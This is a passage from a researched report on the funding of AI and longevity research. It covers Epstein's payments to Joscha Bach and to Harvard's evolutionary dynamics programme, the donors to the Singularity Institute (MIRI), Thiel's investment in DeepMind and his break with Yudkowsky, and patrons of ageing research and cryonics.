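MIT's accounts did not show the whole arrangement. In an October 2013 email released with the Epstein files, Ito told Bach that MIT could pay him only $60,000 a year and that Epstein would "cover the difference outside of the MIT relationship". Bach then requested roughly $100,000 annually from Epstein so that he could support his family in Boston. Money that Epstein paid him directly would not have appeared in MIT's gift records, and Bach declined to speak to the MIT investigators.

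The files also contain Bach's later requests, in which he forwarded flight bookings, school bills and rent bills of $6,500 a month. At that rate, a year's rent would be $78,000, more than the salary MIT had offered him. Some of the money paid for his children's private school in Menlo Park, according to Briefly's *San Francisco AI exec had kids' Menlo Park tuition paid for*, a digest of an SFGATE report. In January 2018, after his bank account had been emptied, he asked Epstein to "pitch in". In February 2019, three months after the Miami Herald's investigation, he asked for help with rent and the cost of moving to California until his next employer could hire him.

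SFGATE put the household money at tens of thousands of dollars. The German broadcaster ZDF, working with Der Spiegel and the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, used emails, chat logs and bank statements to calculate that Epstein paid Bach more than $1 million between 2013 and 2019, nearly three times what Goertzel lists for himself. If that total includes the $300,000 that went through MIT, Epstein spent at least $700,000 on Bach by other routes. The bank statements make the higher figure more credible, although some of the money may have paid for research and travel as well as living costs.

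Bach also worked at Harvard, in Martin Nowak's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics. Harvard's 2020 report found that Epstein had introduced Bach to Nowak in 2014, that Nowak gave Bach access to the offices until 2019, and that Harvard never paid Bach. Axios therefore described the MIT gifts as an indirect way for Epstein to support work at Harvard, which had been refusing Epstein's money since 2008. That fairly describes the effect, but it is less clear whether Epstein planned it, since the Media Lab had its own reasons for wanting a subsidised fellow.

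Bach left MIT in 2016, the year Epstein approved $150,000 for Humanity+ in connection with a visa and salary for Bach. The Harvard programme kept listing Bach as a research scientist until 2019. Harvard's lawyers could not tell whether Epstein was still supporting him, though Bach thanked Epstein in at least two later papers. The emails about rent and school fees have since shown that the support continued.

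In November 2025 Bach answered criticism of emails he had sent Epstein in July 2016, which a House committee had released. In them he made claims about the cognitive development of Black children and women's interest in mathematics. He wrote that ethnicity does not cause cognitive differences, and described his remarks as part of a scientifically untenable private discussion of brain development. In February 2026 he told the newspaper Die Zeit that Epstein's 2008 crimes were "unforgivable and inexcusable". He said that people who knew Epstein had told him Epstein had changed, and that he had never seen any hint of crimes and would have broken off contact if he had.

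Raw Story's *Under-the-radar Epstein email smashes friends' claims they didn't know of crimes* reports that the writer Anand Giridharadas doubts this account. He points to a July 2017 email in which Bach, at Epstein's invitation, described how others saw Epstein, including the common assumption that he was too interested in very young girls. The email proves that Bach knew Epstein's reputation nine years after the conviction. It does not show that Bach knew of continuing abuse, since he could have written the same thing if he believed that Epstein had reformed.

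### Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics

Harvard got far more from Epstein than MIT did, almost all of it before his first arrest. In May 2020, Harvard's then president, Lawrence Bacow, published the findings of its general counsel, Diane Lopez, in *Report Regarding Jeffrey Epstein's Connections to Harvard*. Her team interviewed more than 40 people and searched over 250,000 pages of documents. They counted $9,179,000 in gifts between 1998 and 2007. Most were between $10,000 and $200,000, but a $6.5 million gift in 2003 helped create the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics under Nowak, a mathematician and biologist.

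Axios' *"The Leon Black route" at Harvard* (2020) reported that the programme's first website credited its foundation to Lawrence Summers, then Harvard's president, "following an imaginative proposal by Jeffrey Epstein". The programme had reason to flatter its founding donor, so the phrase is weak evidence that the idea was Epstein's. His gift may also have brought Nowak to Harvard. Leonard's *Epstein and the Ivy Leagues* (2026) quotes an anonymous former student who says that Harvard drew Nowak away from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton by promising him a programme built on Epstein's money, but the claim needs better support.

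Ten years after newspapers reported Epstein's $30 million pledge to Harvard, people at MIT still thought he had given the money. In March 2013, when Ito was looking into Epstein, he wrote to his staff that Epstein "Gave 30M+ to Harvard, I think." That June, Jeffrey Newton, MIT's head of fundraising, told colleagues that Epstein had funded a $25 million centre at Harvard. Both men were considering whether MIT should take Epstein's money, and both thought he had given Harvard roughly three times as much as he had.

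None of the $6.5 million was for AI. Nowak's group used mathematics to study how cooperation evolves, how life began on Earth and how biological networks behave. Bach, an AI researcher, was at the programme from 2014, but Harvard did not pay him. Another $200,000, given between 1998 and 2002, supported the work of the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. Lopez's letter has no breakdown of the remaining $2.5 million or so, some of which could have paid for AI work. Among the gifts with a known purpose, $400,000 went to the AI research of Minsky and Bach, which is 4% of the roughly $10 million Epstein gave the two universities.

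Kosslyn chaired the psychology department when he recommended Epstein for a visiting fellowship there in 2005. Kosslyn's supporting paperwork did not mention the $200,000, and the application form had no question about such conflicts. Lopez concluded that Epstein was unqualified for both the fellowship and his proposed course of study. Harvard readmitted Epstein for a second year, but he withdrew after his arrest in 2006.

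### The 2008 ban and the office on Brattle Square

Drew Faust, Harvard's president since 2007, first heard of Epstein in 2008, when staff asked her to consider a new gift from him. After a briefing on the allegations, she decided that Harvard should take no more of his money. In 2013 Nowak and other members of the mathematics department asked the dean of arts and sciences, Michael Smith, to allow new gifts, and he refused. He later explained that accepting them would have conflicted with Harvard's efforts against sexual assault. The 2020 inquiry found that Harvard had taken nothing from Epstein after his conviction.

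Harvard enforced the ban poorly, partly because nobody formally recorded it. Lopez's team found no document telling Epstein, or the professors he had supported, about Faust's decision, and wrote that Harvard's fundraising office "sent mixed signals on the subject", according to Harvard Magazine's *Martin Nowak Placed on Leave a Second Time*. The ban also went largely unnoticed at MIT. In November 2013 a contact told Ito that Harvard had refused to let one of its professors take Epstein's money. Braceras and colleagues found no evidence that Ito told MIT's administrators, although he had cited Harvard's supposed acceptance of Epstein's donations as a reason for MIT to accept them.

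The ban covered gifts, but no Harvard policy stopped a professor from inviting Epstein in. He visited the programme's offices on Brattle Square more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Reports Jeffrey Epstein Gifts* (2020) quotes the inquiry's findings that Nowak had authorised entry cards for Epstein and his assistants, and that they also had the code for the programme's door and a key to Office 610, which the staff called "Jeffrey's Office". Epstein still had a visitor's card after Harvard tightened security in 2017. Lopez's team found that he mostly used the visits to talk to prominent academics, and found no evidence that he met undergraduates.

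The programme had also put up a page about Epstein on its Harvard website at his request. It removed the page in October 2014, after advocates for survivors of sexual assault complained.

People often confuse Epstein's long use of the office with his visiting fellowship. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Harvard that Epstein had kept both after his conviction. He did keep the office, but Harvard's inquiry found that he had given up the fellowship in 2006.

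### Leon Black and the brokered gifts

Epstein also brokered gifts from other donors, who gave at his urging or claimed urging. When his $6.5 million ran out and Harvard would not accept more from him, he introduced Nowak to Leon Black, a co-founder of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Black had no previous connection with Nowak, according to Axios, but he gave $7 million between 2011 and 2015, more than Epstein had given to start the programme. Epstein also introduced a Harvard Medical School professor to a donor who then supported the professor's research.

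Lopez found that Epstein or his associates had helped to arrange the transactions with one of these two donors, an alumnus with a long record of giving to Harvard. Both donors told her that they had independently decided to support the research and had used their own money, and her team found nothing to contradict them. The team also found that Harvard's fundraisers knew Epstein was encouraging others to give and did nothing to discourage it. This did not break any rule, because Harvard had none on the subject. Raskin says the fundraisers encouraged Epstein's involvement.

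The donors' account is compatible with Epstein's role. Black could easily have chosen freely to fund Nowak's work and still never have heard of it without Epstein. A ban on Epstein's own donations could not stop him from directing a friend's, and Nowak still had good reason to stay close to him.

At MIT, Epstein claimed credit for much larger sums than he gave. He said he had arranged two anonymous gifts to the Media Lab in 2014, $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from Black, which together would be about eight times the total of his own gifts. Gates's representatives say that Epstein had nothing to do with the $2 million and that Gates's support for MIT long predates his limited dealings with Epstein. Black had acknowledged giving to charities affiliated with Epstein but had not said whether Epstein asked him to give to MIT. Braceras and colleagues found no evidence that either gift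 was Epstein's money. Epstein had already claimed credit for two MIT projects he never funded, so his claim about the Gates gift is weak evidence.

Raskin also says that Harvard's inquiry missed "a series of donations Mr. Epstein made after the 2008 ban". That would contradict the inquiry's main finding, but his letter does not list any such gifts to the university. The payments it describes are Black's $7 million, which the inquiry had already covered, and at least $15,000 that Epstein appears to have sent to two young women in Romania in 2009 through Nowak and a graduate student. Raskin's claim that the inquiry understated how close Epstein was to faculty members is better supported, because the inquiry predated the release of the Epstein files by more than five years.

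### What happened to Lloyd and Nowak

Ito resigned in September 2019. MIT placed Lloyd on paid leave when it released the Goodwin Procter findings on 10 January 2020 (The Tech, *Goodwin Procter report says senior members of MIT’s administration approved Epstein’s donations*, 2020). Braceras and colleagues had concluded that Lloyd deliberately kept Epstein's record from MIT in 2012 so that mid-level staff would process the gifts. He admitted to them that he had been "professionally remiss" but denied misleading MIT about where the money came from.

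A later MIT review partly supported Lloyd. It found that he had not tried to get round MIT's vetting or conceal the donor's name, though most of its members thought he should have told MIT what he knew about Epstein's past. MIT limited his pay and his fundraising from outside donors, and required him to train in professional conduct. He kept his tenured professorship. The two reviews disagree about what Lloyd intended, and the emails fit either reading. Epstein plainly meant the gifts as a test, and Lloyd gave the staff the assistant's name, but anyone who asked her would have learnt within minutes who the donor was.

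Harvard put Nowak on paid leave in May 2020, on the day it published its report. In 2021 it closed the Program for Evolutionary Dynamics and barred him for two years from leading new grants or taking on new students or researchers. The law professor Lawrence Lessig complained at the time that Harvard was using "a scapegoat" to hide its own past. The complaint was partly fair, because Harvard's fundraisers had known about the brokered gifts and its rules had allowed the visits, but Nowak had authorised the entry cards himself. Harvard lifted the sanctions in 2023.

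Nowak's second leave began on 26 February 2026, after a faculty panel reviewed the newly released Epstein files and recommended a formal investigation. His name appears in the files more than 8,000 times. They include records of the 2009 payments to Romania, which Nature described as scholarship money for two young mathematicians, and travel bookings that Epstein's assistant made in 2014 for Nowak and a graduate student to visit Epstein's island. Harvard has not said which documents the investigation concerns, and nobody has accused Nowak of a crime. The leave is paid, and colleagues have taken over his teaching. Harvard had announced no outcome when Raskin wrote to the university on 17 June 2026.

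## Patrons who shared the researchers' beliefs: the Singularity Institute and DeepMind

Epstein collected scientists at MIT and Harvard from fields as different as quantum physics and design. The patrons of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave for a different reason. They shared its staff's belief that machines would one day outthink people and that a small group working early could affect how that went. The institute was obscure and its founder was self-taught, so it could offer them little prestige.

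The two kinds of patron overlap, since Epstein was also curious about AGI, and a donor's motives are hard to see from outside. Donors' reactions when researchers change their minds are more revealing. A patron who collects scientists still has his scientist, but one who gave to support an idea may feel that he has lost what he paid for, as Peter Thiel, the institute's main early backer, eventually did.

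### From the Atkinses to Thiel

Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, met in 1998 on a mailing list for Extropians, an early transhumanist group. In 2000 they paid for Yudkowsky to start the institute. The amount is not public. *Top Contributors*, the donor list of the institute (now MIRI), names only people who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised, and the Atkinses are not on it.

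*SIAI* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009, is the fullest account of its early finances. Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. It told the tax authorities that no public donations funded these grants, because he was also an officer. Insiders such as the Atkinses are therefore the most likely source. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000.

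Under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, the Singularity Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the Singularity Summit conferences and won Thiel as a donor, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In February 2006 Thiel put up $100,000 for a fundraising challenge, in which a large donor promises to match what smaller donors give. He also joined the institute's advisory board, according to Live Forever Club, a longevity website. The Hong Kong grants had a similar condition, under which a private donor's contribution of a tenth released public money.

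Thiel provided half of a $400,000 fund for the 2007 challenge, but the tax filings list only $125,000 from him that year. The other $75,000 may have fallen into another tax year, or small donors may not have given enough for his full share to be paid out. Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell supplied most of the institute's donations in 2007.

| Period | Donor | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
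| From 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Not public | None |
| 2006 | Peter Thiel | $100,000 | Challenge fund |
| 2007 | Peter Thiel | $125,000 | Tax return |
| 2007 | Robert Zahra | $123,000 | Tax return |
| 2007 | Brian Cartmell | $75,000 | Tax return |
| All years to April 2026 | Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | MIRI's list |
| All years to April 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | MIRI's list |
| All years to April 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | MIRI's list |
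| All years to April 2026 | Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | MIRI's list |

MIRI credits its active donors with any matching money their gifts drew in, so the totals at the bottom of the table may overlap.

MIRI does not publish Thiel's gifts by year, but they probably stopped before 2015. In October 2025 MIRI ranked everyone who had given since 2015 by the size of their donations, and the Thiel Foundation, whose total would have placed it third, was missing. If that total includes what Thiel gave in 2006 and 2007, about $1.4 million came between 2008 and 2014, or about $200,000 a year. That yearly amount would have covered the 2011 salaries of Yudkowsky and the chief operating officer and left about $70,000.

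The Singularity Institute was a minor cause for Thiel. His foundation spent $11 million on charitable purposes in 2012, according to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*, nearly seven times what it gave the institute in all. He also pledged a larger sum, $3.5 million, to longevity research in September 2006.

The institute had few other large donors, and *SIAI* found that the institute's savings would not have paid for another year's work. In 2009 the institute reported that a contractor had stolen $118,803, almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007. That same year, $50,000 of Epstein's money passed through its accounts, and its control over its books was so weak that it could easily have missed his name on a cheque.

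The Singularity Institute struggled to win support from people who did not share its beliefs. In June 2010, when Thiel was giving money to it, GiveWell published a post whose author took the risks of AI seriously and regretted that many people laughed them off, but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

### Tallinn and the later donors

Tallinn came to the institute after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and seeking him out. MIRI put his gifts at $1,085,447 in October 2025 and at $1,631,447 by 30 April 2026. The increase took his total past the Thiel Foundation's by less than $5,000.

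Tallinn's own entry on the list understates his contribution because he also largely finances the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given MIRI more than $3.3 million. Counting both, he may be responsible for close to $5 million, three times Thiel's total.

By then the institute depended less on any one man. Its summer fundraiser in 2015, which Soares (2015), its executive director, called its biggest so far, raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, later became by far the largest supporter. It awarded $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. The 2020 grant alone was almost five times everything the Thiel Foundation gave. People who made money in cryptocurrency have also made several large gifts. Vitalik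 Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has given $5.4 million.

### Why the institute stopped trying to build AGI

The Atkinses funded the Singularity Institute to make superhuman AI happen sooner. Yudkowsky wrote a "Plan to Singularity", and the institute launched a project to create Flare, a programming language in which such an AI could be written. By 2005 the institute was working on how to keep such an AI from doing harm. It may have changed direction because a donor wanted it to, or because its staff had changed their minds.

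The two best-known donors began giving too late to have asked for the change. Thiel's earliest recorded gift came in February 2006, and Tallinn appeared several years later. Only the Atkinses were giving money early enough to have asked for it, and there is no sign that they did. They had backed the opposite plan, so Yudkowsky had to persuade them to accept the new one, or at least keep them as donors.

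Yudkowsky's account also suggests that the change came from the staff. In blog posts from 2008, he wrote that in the early 2000s he came to see his earlier reasoning as badly mistaken. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right, and once he stopped believing this, building one quickly looked reckless. He wrote the posts years later and had an interest in appearing to have reached this view alone, but he is unlikely to have changed his mind for money, because doing so threatened his only funding.

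Donors could press their views through the institute's board. By 2011 they held most of its seats, according to a comment in an online discussion of the institute's accounts. But they had joined because they agreed with Yudkowsky's essays, so they had little reason to overrule him.

The institute spent a decade trying to work out mathematically how to make a powerful AI safe, then concluded that nobody would solve the problem in time. In January 2024 it announced that it had changed course again, moving its priorities to policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

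The institute's finances are the best evidence about this later change in strategy. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and when it held one in 2025 it did not know how much support the new strategy would attract, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Individuals gave $1,802,437, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added about $1.6 million. The total was the most the institute had ever raised in a fundraiser, but little more than half of its $6 million target. The staff had therefore changed the strategy before they knew who would pay for it. Some donors may have encouraged them in private, but an institute following its donors' instructions would have had a better idea of how much they would give.

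### The Singularity Summits

The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, in cooperation with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books had popularised the singularity. The San Francisco Chronicle described it as a Bay Area "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The conference took place every year until 2012, in California or New York.

Admission to the Summit was free at first, so donors in effect covered the audience's costs. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, about as much as Thiel had contributed to the whole institute the year before. From 2008 the organisers charged for tickets and took sponsorship, and by 2010 the conference made a surplus. At the end of 2012 the institute sold it, together with the name "Singularity", to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that ran courses on new technology.

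A researcher with an unfashionable idea normally sought funding by writing to strangers. At the Summit he could speak to people who had bought tickets because the idea excited them, and some of them were rich. Goertzel, the institute's director of research, spoke there in October 2009 on virtual pets, robot children and "artificial bioscientists" as routes to a beneficial AGI. The GiveWell blogger who wrote the sceptical post planned to attend the 2010 Summit to learn more.

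The conference itself gave the speakers no money, and it is hard to tell how many found a backer there. *SIAI* counted the Summit as a success because it raised awareness and built networks, but admitted that these benefits are hard to measure. One introduction connected with the Summit led to a company that Google bought for more than $500 million.

### How DeepMind reached its first investors

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both wanted to build an AGI. Hassabis was a chess master who had designed video games and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg was a New Zealander who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg spoke at that August's Summit in San Francisco.

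Legg knew people from the Summit and introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a Substack post on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and had planned his approach around it. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Thiel invited DeepMind's three founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which draws on the New York Times, calls this DeepMind's first significant investment.

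Hassabis says he spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel, so Yudkowsky's introduction may have saved him time more than it made the deal possible. He says Thiel had never invested outside the United States and needed some persuading that a big technology company could succeed in London.

An online discussion titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* gave the impression that both men had funded the company from the start, and Tallinn wrote in to correct it. He said he had not taken part in the first round of investment. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also advised DeepMind.

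LittleSis also lists Elon Musk, the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister and the Hong Kong venture firm Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's early investors. Of the group, Thiel and Tallinn were the ones who had also been funding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had been warning about AGI for years when he made the introduction. The institute, which now wants work on AGI halted, thus helped one of the leading companies doing that work raise money.

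### What a share buys that a gift does not

Thiel's single cheque to DeepMind was about $600,000 larger than everything his foundation has given the institute, and it bought him something he could sell. An investor in a young company usually gets preferred shares. Their terms vary from deal to deal, but they commonly include:

- repayment ahead of the founders and staff if the company is sold for a low price;
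- regular information about the accounts;
- the option to buy more shares in later rounds, so as to keep the same percentage of the company;
- a say in large decisions, such as a sale.

The donor to an American charity has none of these, and if the charity closes, whatever is left must go to another charitable purpose.

Tallinn's 1 per cent stake in DeepMind would have been worth more than $5 million when the company sold for more than $500 million, before any adjustment for the terms of his shares. That is over three times the donations MIRI lists under his own name, and about equal to his total if the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are included.

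Stopping also has different consequences for an investor than for a donor. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against putting more into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book. The review rightly calls "too mainstream" a bizarre description of an AGI company in 2012. An investor who declines to buy more still owns his existing shares, but a donor has no stake to keep, so Thiel's influence over the institute ended with his last gift.

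DeepMind had to find the money elsewhere. Hassabis disliked fundraising and was not keen to join Google, but he sold the company to it in 2014 and gave up much of his control, apparently so that he could get on with the science. A charity in the same position cannot sell itself, so it has to shrink or find another donor.

### Thiel breaks with the institute

Thiel explained his disappointment with the institute in a January 2023 talk to the Oxford Union, a student debating society. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage. As he remembered it, the institute had once "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little care along the way. By 2015, when he got back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He said the institute had turned into an "escapist Burning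 Man camp", referring to the arts festival in Nevada, and had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite".

As proof, Thiel cited Yudkowsky's April 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests and should instead aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel replied that people who will not try very hard do not deserve much dignity. Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, but its pessimism was sincere.

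Thiel's memory is only partly right. The institute had been working on the dangers of AI since 2005, before his first recorded gift, so he was never funding an effort simply to speed up AI. Its staff did become less hopeful. In 2006 they thought they could help build a safe AGI, but by 2022 Yudkowsky thought nobody would. That was a loss for a patron who wanted the technology, even if the institute had warned him about the danger from the beginning.

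In August 2024 Peter Thiel was more generous to his old friends' arguments. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, excerpted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said he disliked both Luddites and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. But he thought that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He agreed that Silicon Valley's assurances could turn out to be propaganda and that the military race with China had no good ending. If people were heading for the glue factory like old horses, he said, he would probably want to become a Luddite himself. He objected mainly to the remedy of global control over computing power, which sounded worse to him than the risk, and he expected regulators to slow AI as they had slowed medicine.

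In September 2025 Thiel put the quarrel in religious terms. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world, and the Washington Post obtained recordings. Thiel said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but that today's version would be a Luddite opposed to all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily dates the first lecture to 15 September, the day before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book calling for a halt.

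Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's reply, in which he wrote that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief. He did not address the charge of Luddism. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page still gives the institute's purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to stop all science. Thiel has a stronger case when he says that MIRI wants to stop this particular technology, at least for now.

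Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and in July he and Sam Wolfe published their second essay on the subject in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. They describe the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who uses fear of climate change, nuclear war and AI to justify a world authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that they see campaigners such as Yudkowsky as unwitting helpers of the Antichrist, naive rather than wicked. He objects that nobody can debate the details of an AI law in good faith with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist.

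### Why Thiel is a controversial donor

Most of the hostility to Thiel concerns his politics. He was the only major figure in Silicon Valley to back Donald Trump in the 2016 election, according to AFP. He later paid for much of J.D. Vance's Senate campaign, when Vance looked unlikely to win, and Vance later became vice-president. Critics also dislike his company Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, and his long campaign against regulation.

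Lichtenberg also complains that the people Thiel casts as the Antichrist's helpers are the ones who would regulate his investments. This possible self-interest is a good reason to examine Thiel's arguments closely, but it does not refute them, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. Thiel has also argued against regulation for about thirty years, longer than he has owned shares in AI companies.

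These objections to Thiel concern lawful political activity and business, and people's views of them will depend largely on their own politics. Epstein was a convicted sex offender when he gave most of his money to MIT and Goertzel. MIRI's donor list includes $132,226 from Alameda Research, a firm at the centre of the fraud case that sent its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to prison. It would be unfair to group Thiel with either man because all three gave money to AI researchers.

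The Thiel Foundation had apparently stopped giving to the institute before 2015, so the institute never had to decide whether to accept Thiel's money after he endorsed Trump in 2016.

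## Money for longevity research and cryonics

In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to longevity research, more than twice what his foundation has given MIRI in total. He hoped to use the results himself, as did many of the field's other donors. In case the research comes too late, some have also signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a dead body in the hope that doctors can later revive it.

### Repairing the body or preserving it

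Aubrey de Grey called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. He sorted the damage of ageing into seven kinds, including the loss of cells, the build-up of waste inside and between cells, and worn-out cells that do not die when they should. He proposed that doctors periodically repair this damage, with a separate therapy for each kind, rather than try to slow it. If the therapies improved faster than their first patients aged, those patients might never grow old, which is how de Grey arrived at lifespans of a thousand years or more.

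Most biologists of ageing did not believe Aubrey de Grey. In 2005, 28 of them wrote in the journal EMBO Reports that none of his proposed therapies had been shown to lengthen the life of any animal. In 2016, researchers at the Mayo Clinic made mice live longer with one of those therapies, clearing out worn-out cells, though nobody has repeated the effect in people.

Cryonics is for people who expect to die before such therapies exist. *The Iceman* (Lepore, 2010) describes the procedure planned for Robert Ettinger, a founder of the movement who was then 91. After his death, staff would drain his blood, pump antifreeze into his arteries to keep ice crystals from tearing his cells apart, drill holes in his skull and store him in liquid nitrogen at −320°F (−196°C). Ettinger expected scientists to thaw him in 50 to 200 years and make him young again, though nobody has revived a mammal from that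 temperature. His mother, his two wives and 92 other people were already in storage near his house in Michigan.

Donors who hope to benefit are common in both fields because everyone ages, and even the rich cannot buy a treatment that does not exist, only pay to have it developed sooner. Fortune (2016) reported that Larry Ellison had called mortality "incomprehensible", that Thiel wanted to live to 120, and that the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov planned to live to 10,000. Thiel has also said he will have his body frozen, according to Coda Story.

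This kind of self-interest is fairly harmless, since a therapy that worked for Thiel would work for other people too. But it gives a donor a reason to prefer research that might produce results within his own lifetime.

### Thiel's pledge and de Grey's inheritance

Thiel's $3.5 million had two parts. He promised $500,000 over three years for a pilot project led by de Grey, according to Digital Journal's *PayPal Co-Founder Funds Controversial Group Hoping to Make Humans Immortal*. He also offered up to $3 million in matching funds, adding 50 cents for every dollar that anyone gave the Methuselah Foundation for SENS research before the end of 2009, according to the longevity blog Fight Aging!'s *Peter Thiel Gives Us All a $6 Million Challenge*.

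Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, but the foundation had to raise $6 million from other donors to collect all of it. Only $500,000 came without that condition. The target was demanding, because the foundation had raised a little over $3.5 million in pledges in the previous couple of years, some of it for the mouse prize. It is unclear how much of the other $3 million Thiel paid, yet later accounts treat the whole pledge as a payment. Fortune wrote that he gave de Grey the $3.5 million to start the foundation, which was already three years old.

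The writer Paul Boutin attended the signing at Thiel's house in San Francisco and asked him why he had chosen this organisation. According to Boutin's paraphrase, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *From Around the Web on Thiel's $3.5 Million Donation* (2006), Thiel thought that investors and scientists were chasing quick profits from treating the effects of ageing, such as cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and neglecting its causes. He was right about the neglect, but some of it came from biologists who had examined de Grey's plan and rejected it.

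In 2009, as the matching offer was running out, de Grey's research programme left the Methuselah Foundation and became a separate charity, now usually called the SENS Research Foundation. De Grey himself was its next big patron. He inherited $16.5 million when his mother died in 2011 and assigned $13 million of it to SENS research, according to Wikiwand's *SENS Research Foundation*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. By 2013 the money had roughly doubled the charity's annual budget.

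De Grey gave nearly four times the maximum Thiel had offered. The gift is good evidence that he believed his own claims, since he could have kept the money. It also meant he did not have to convince anyone else that the research deserved that money. But the money then belonged to the charity, and he lost control of it when the charity dismissed him in 2021.

### Larry Ellison's foundation

Ellison spent far more than either man, on more conventional science. In the 1990s he became friends with Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning molecular biologist, and in 1997 they set up the Ellison Medical Foundation, with Lederberg as chief scientific adviser. Over 15 years it gave $430 million to 600 researchers, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors.

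The foundation paid for basic research into how organisms age and why the risk of disease rises with age. It did not back de Grey's repair programme, but he still admired the foundation. His 2011 article *Why Aren't More Wealthy People Funding Aging Research* cited Ellison and David Murdock, the chairman of the Dole Food Company, as proof that some very rich people took the subject seriously.

Two years later Ellison's foundation stopped making ageing grants. Fight Aging!'s *Ellison Medical Foundation to Cease Funding Aging Research* quotes a statement from a business newspaper that the foundation would honour existing grants, but that its future work might be "broader and outside the medical research sphere". VentureBeat, citing the San Francisco Business Times, attributed the decision to a funding crunch. Ellison was one of the richest people in the world, so a shortage of money at his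 foundation was his choice. The death in 2008 of Lederberg, whose friendship with Ellison had led to the foundation, may have weakened Ellison's interest, though neither report mentions it.

The timing puzzled people in the field because Google had announced Calico, its ageing research company, only a few months earlier, and some scientists hoped Calico would draw in other funders. In 2016 Ellison turned to cancer research and gave $200 million for a new institute at the University of Southern California.

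### Saul Kent and William Faloon

Kent and Faloon made their money from the Life Extension Foundation, which they founded in Florida in 1980. It sold vitamins and other supplements by mail to people who hoped to live longer, and published the magazine in which de Grey praised Ellison. Kent had been involved in cryonics since the 1960s, when he helped found the Cryonics Society of New York.

Profits from the supplements helped to pay for 21st Century Medicine, a California laboratory that develops antifreeze mixtures for cooling organs without forming ice. Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, uses one of these mixtures. In 2009 the laboratory's scientists reported that they had cooled a rabbit's kidney to about −130°C, warmed it and transplanted it, and that the rabbit had lived on that kidney alone. Preserving one rabbit kidney is far from preserving a whole person, but the result is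 better evidence than cryonics had before. Ordinary medicine could use the same method to store organs for transplant.

The total is hard to establish because part of the money went into companies that Kent and Faloon controlled, which did not publish accounts as a charity must. The two men also fought the US Food and Drug Administration for years over their products. Its agents raided them in 1987 and a grand jury indicted them in 1991, but prosecutors had dropped all the charges by 1996. Kent died in 2023.

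Their customers also helped fund the research in a small way, although most only meant to buy vitamins. This gave the research a steady income that did not depend on a billionaire's continued interest. It also meant that the owners of a magazine reporting on longevity science were selling supplements to its readers.

### The PulseChain donations of 2021

In early 2018 the SENS Research Foundation, which had an annual budget of $4 million, received about $6.5 million in bitcoin and ether within a few months, some of it from Vitalik Buterin. (Quartz prints "billion", plainly an error.) The foundation sold such gifts at once, usually for dollars. Three years later it received several times that annual budget in two days.

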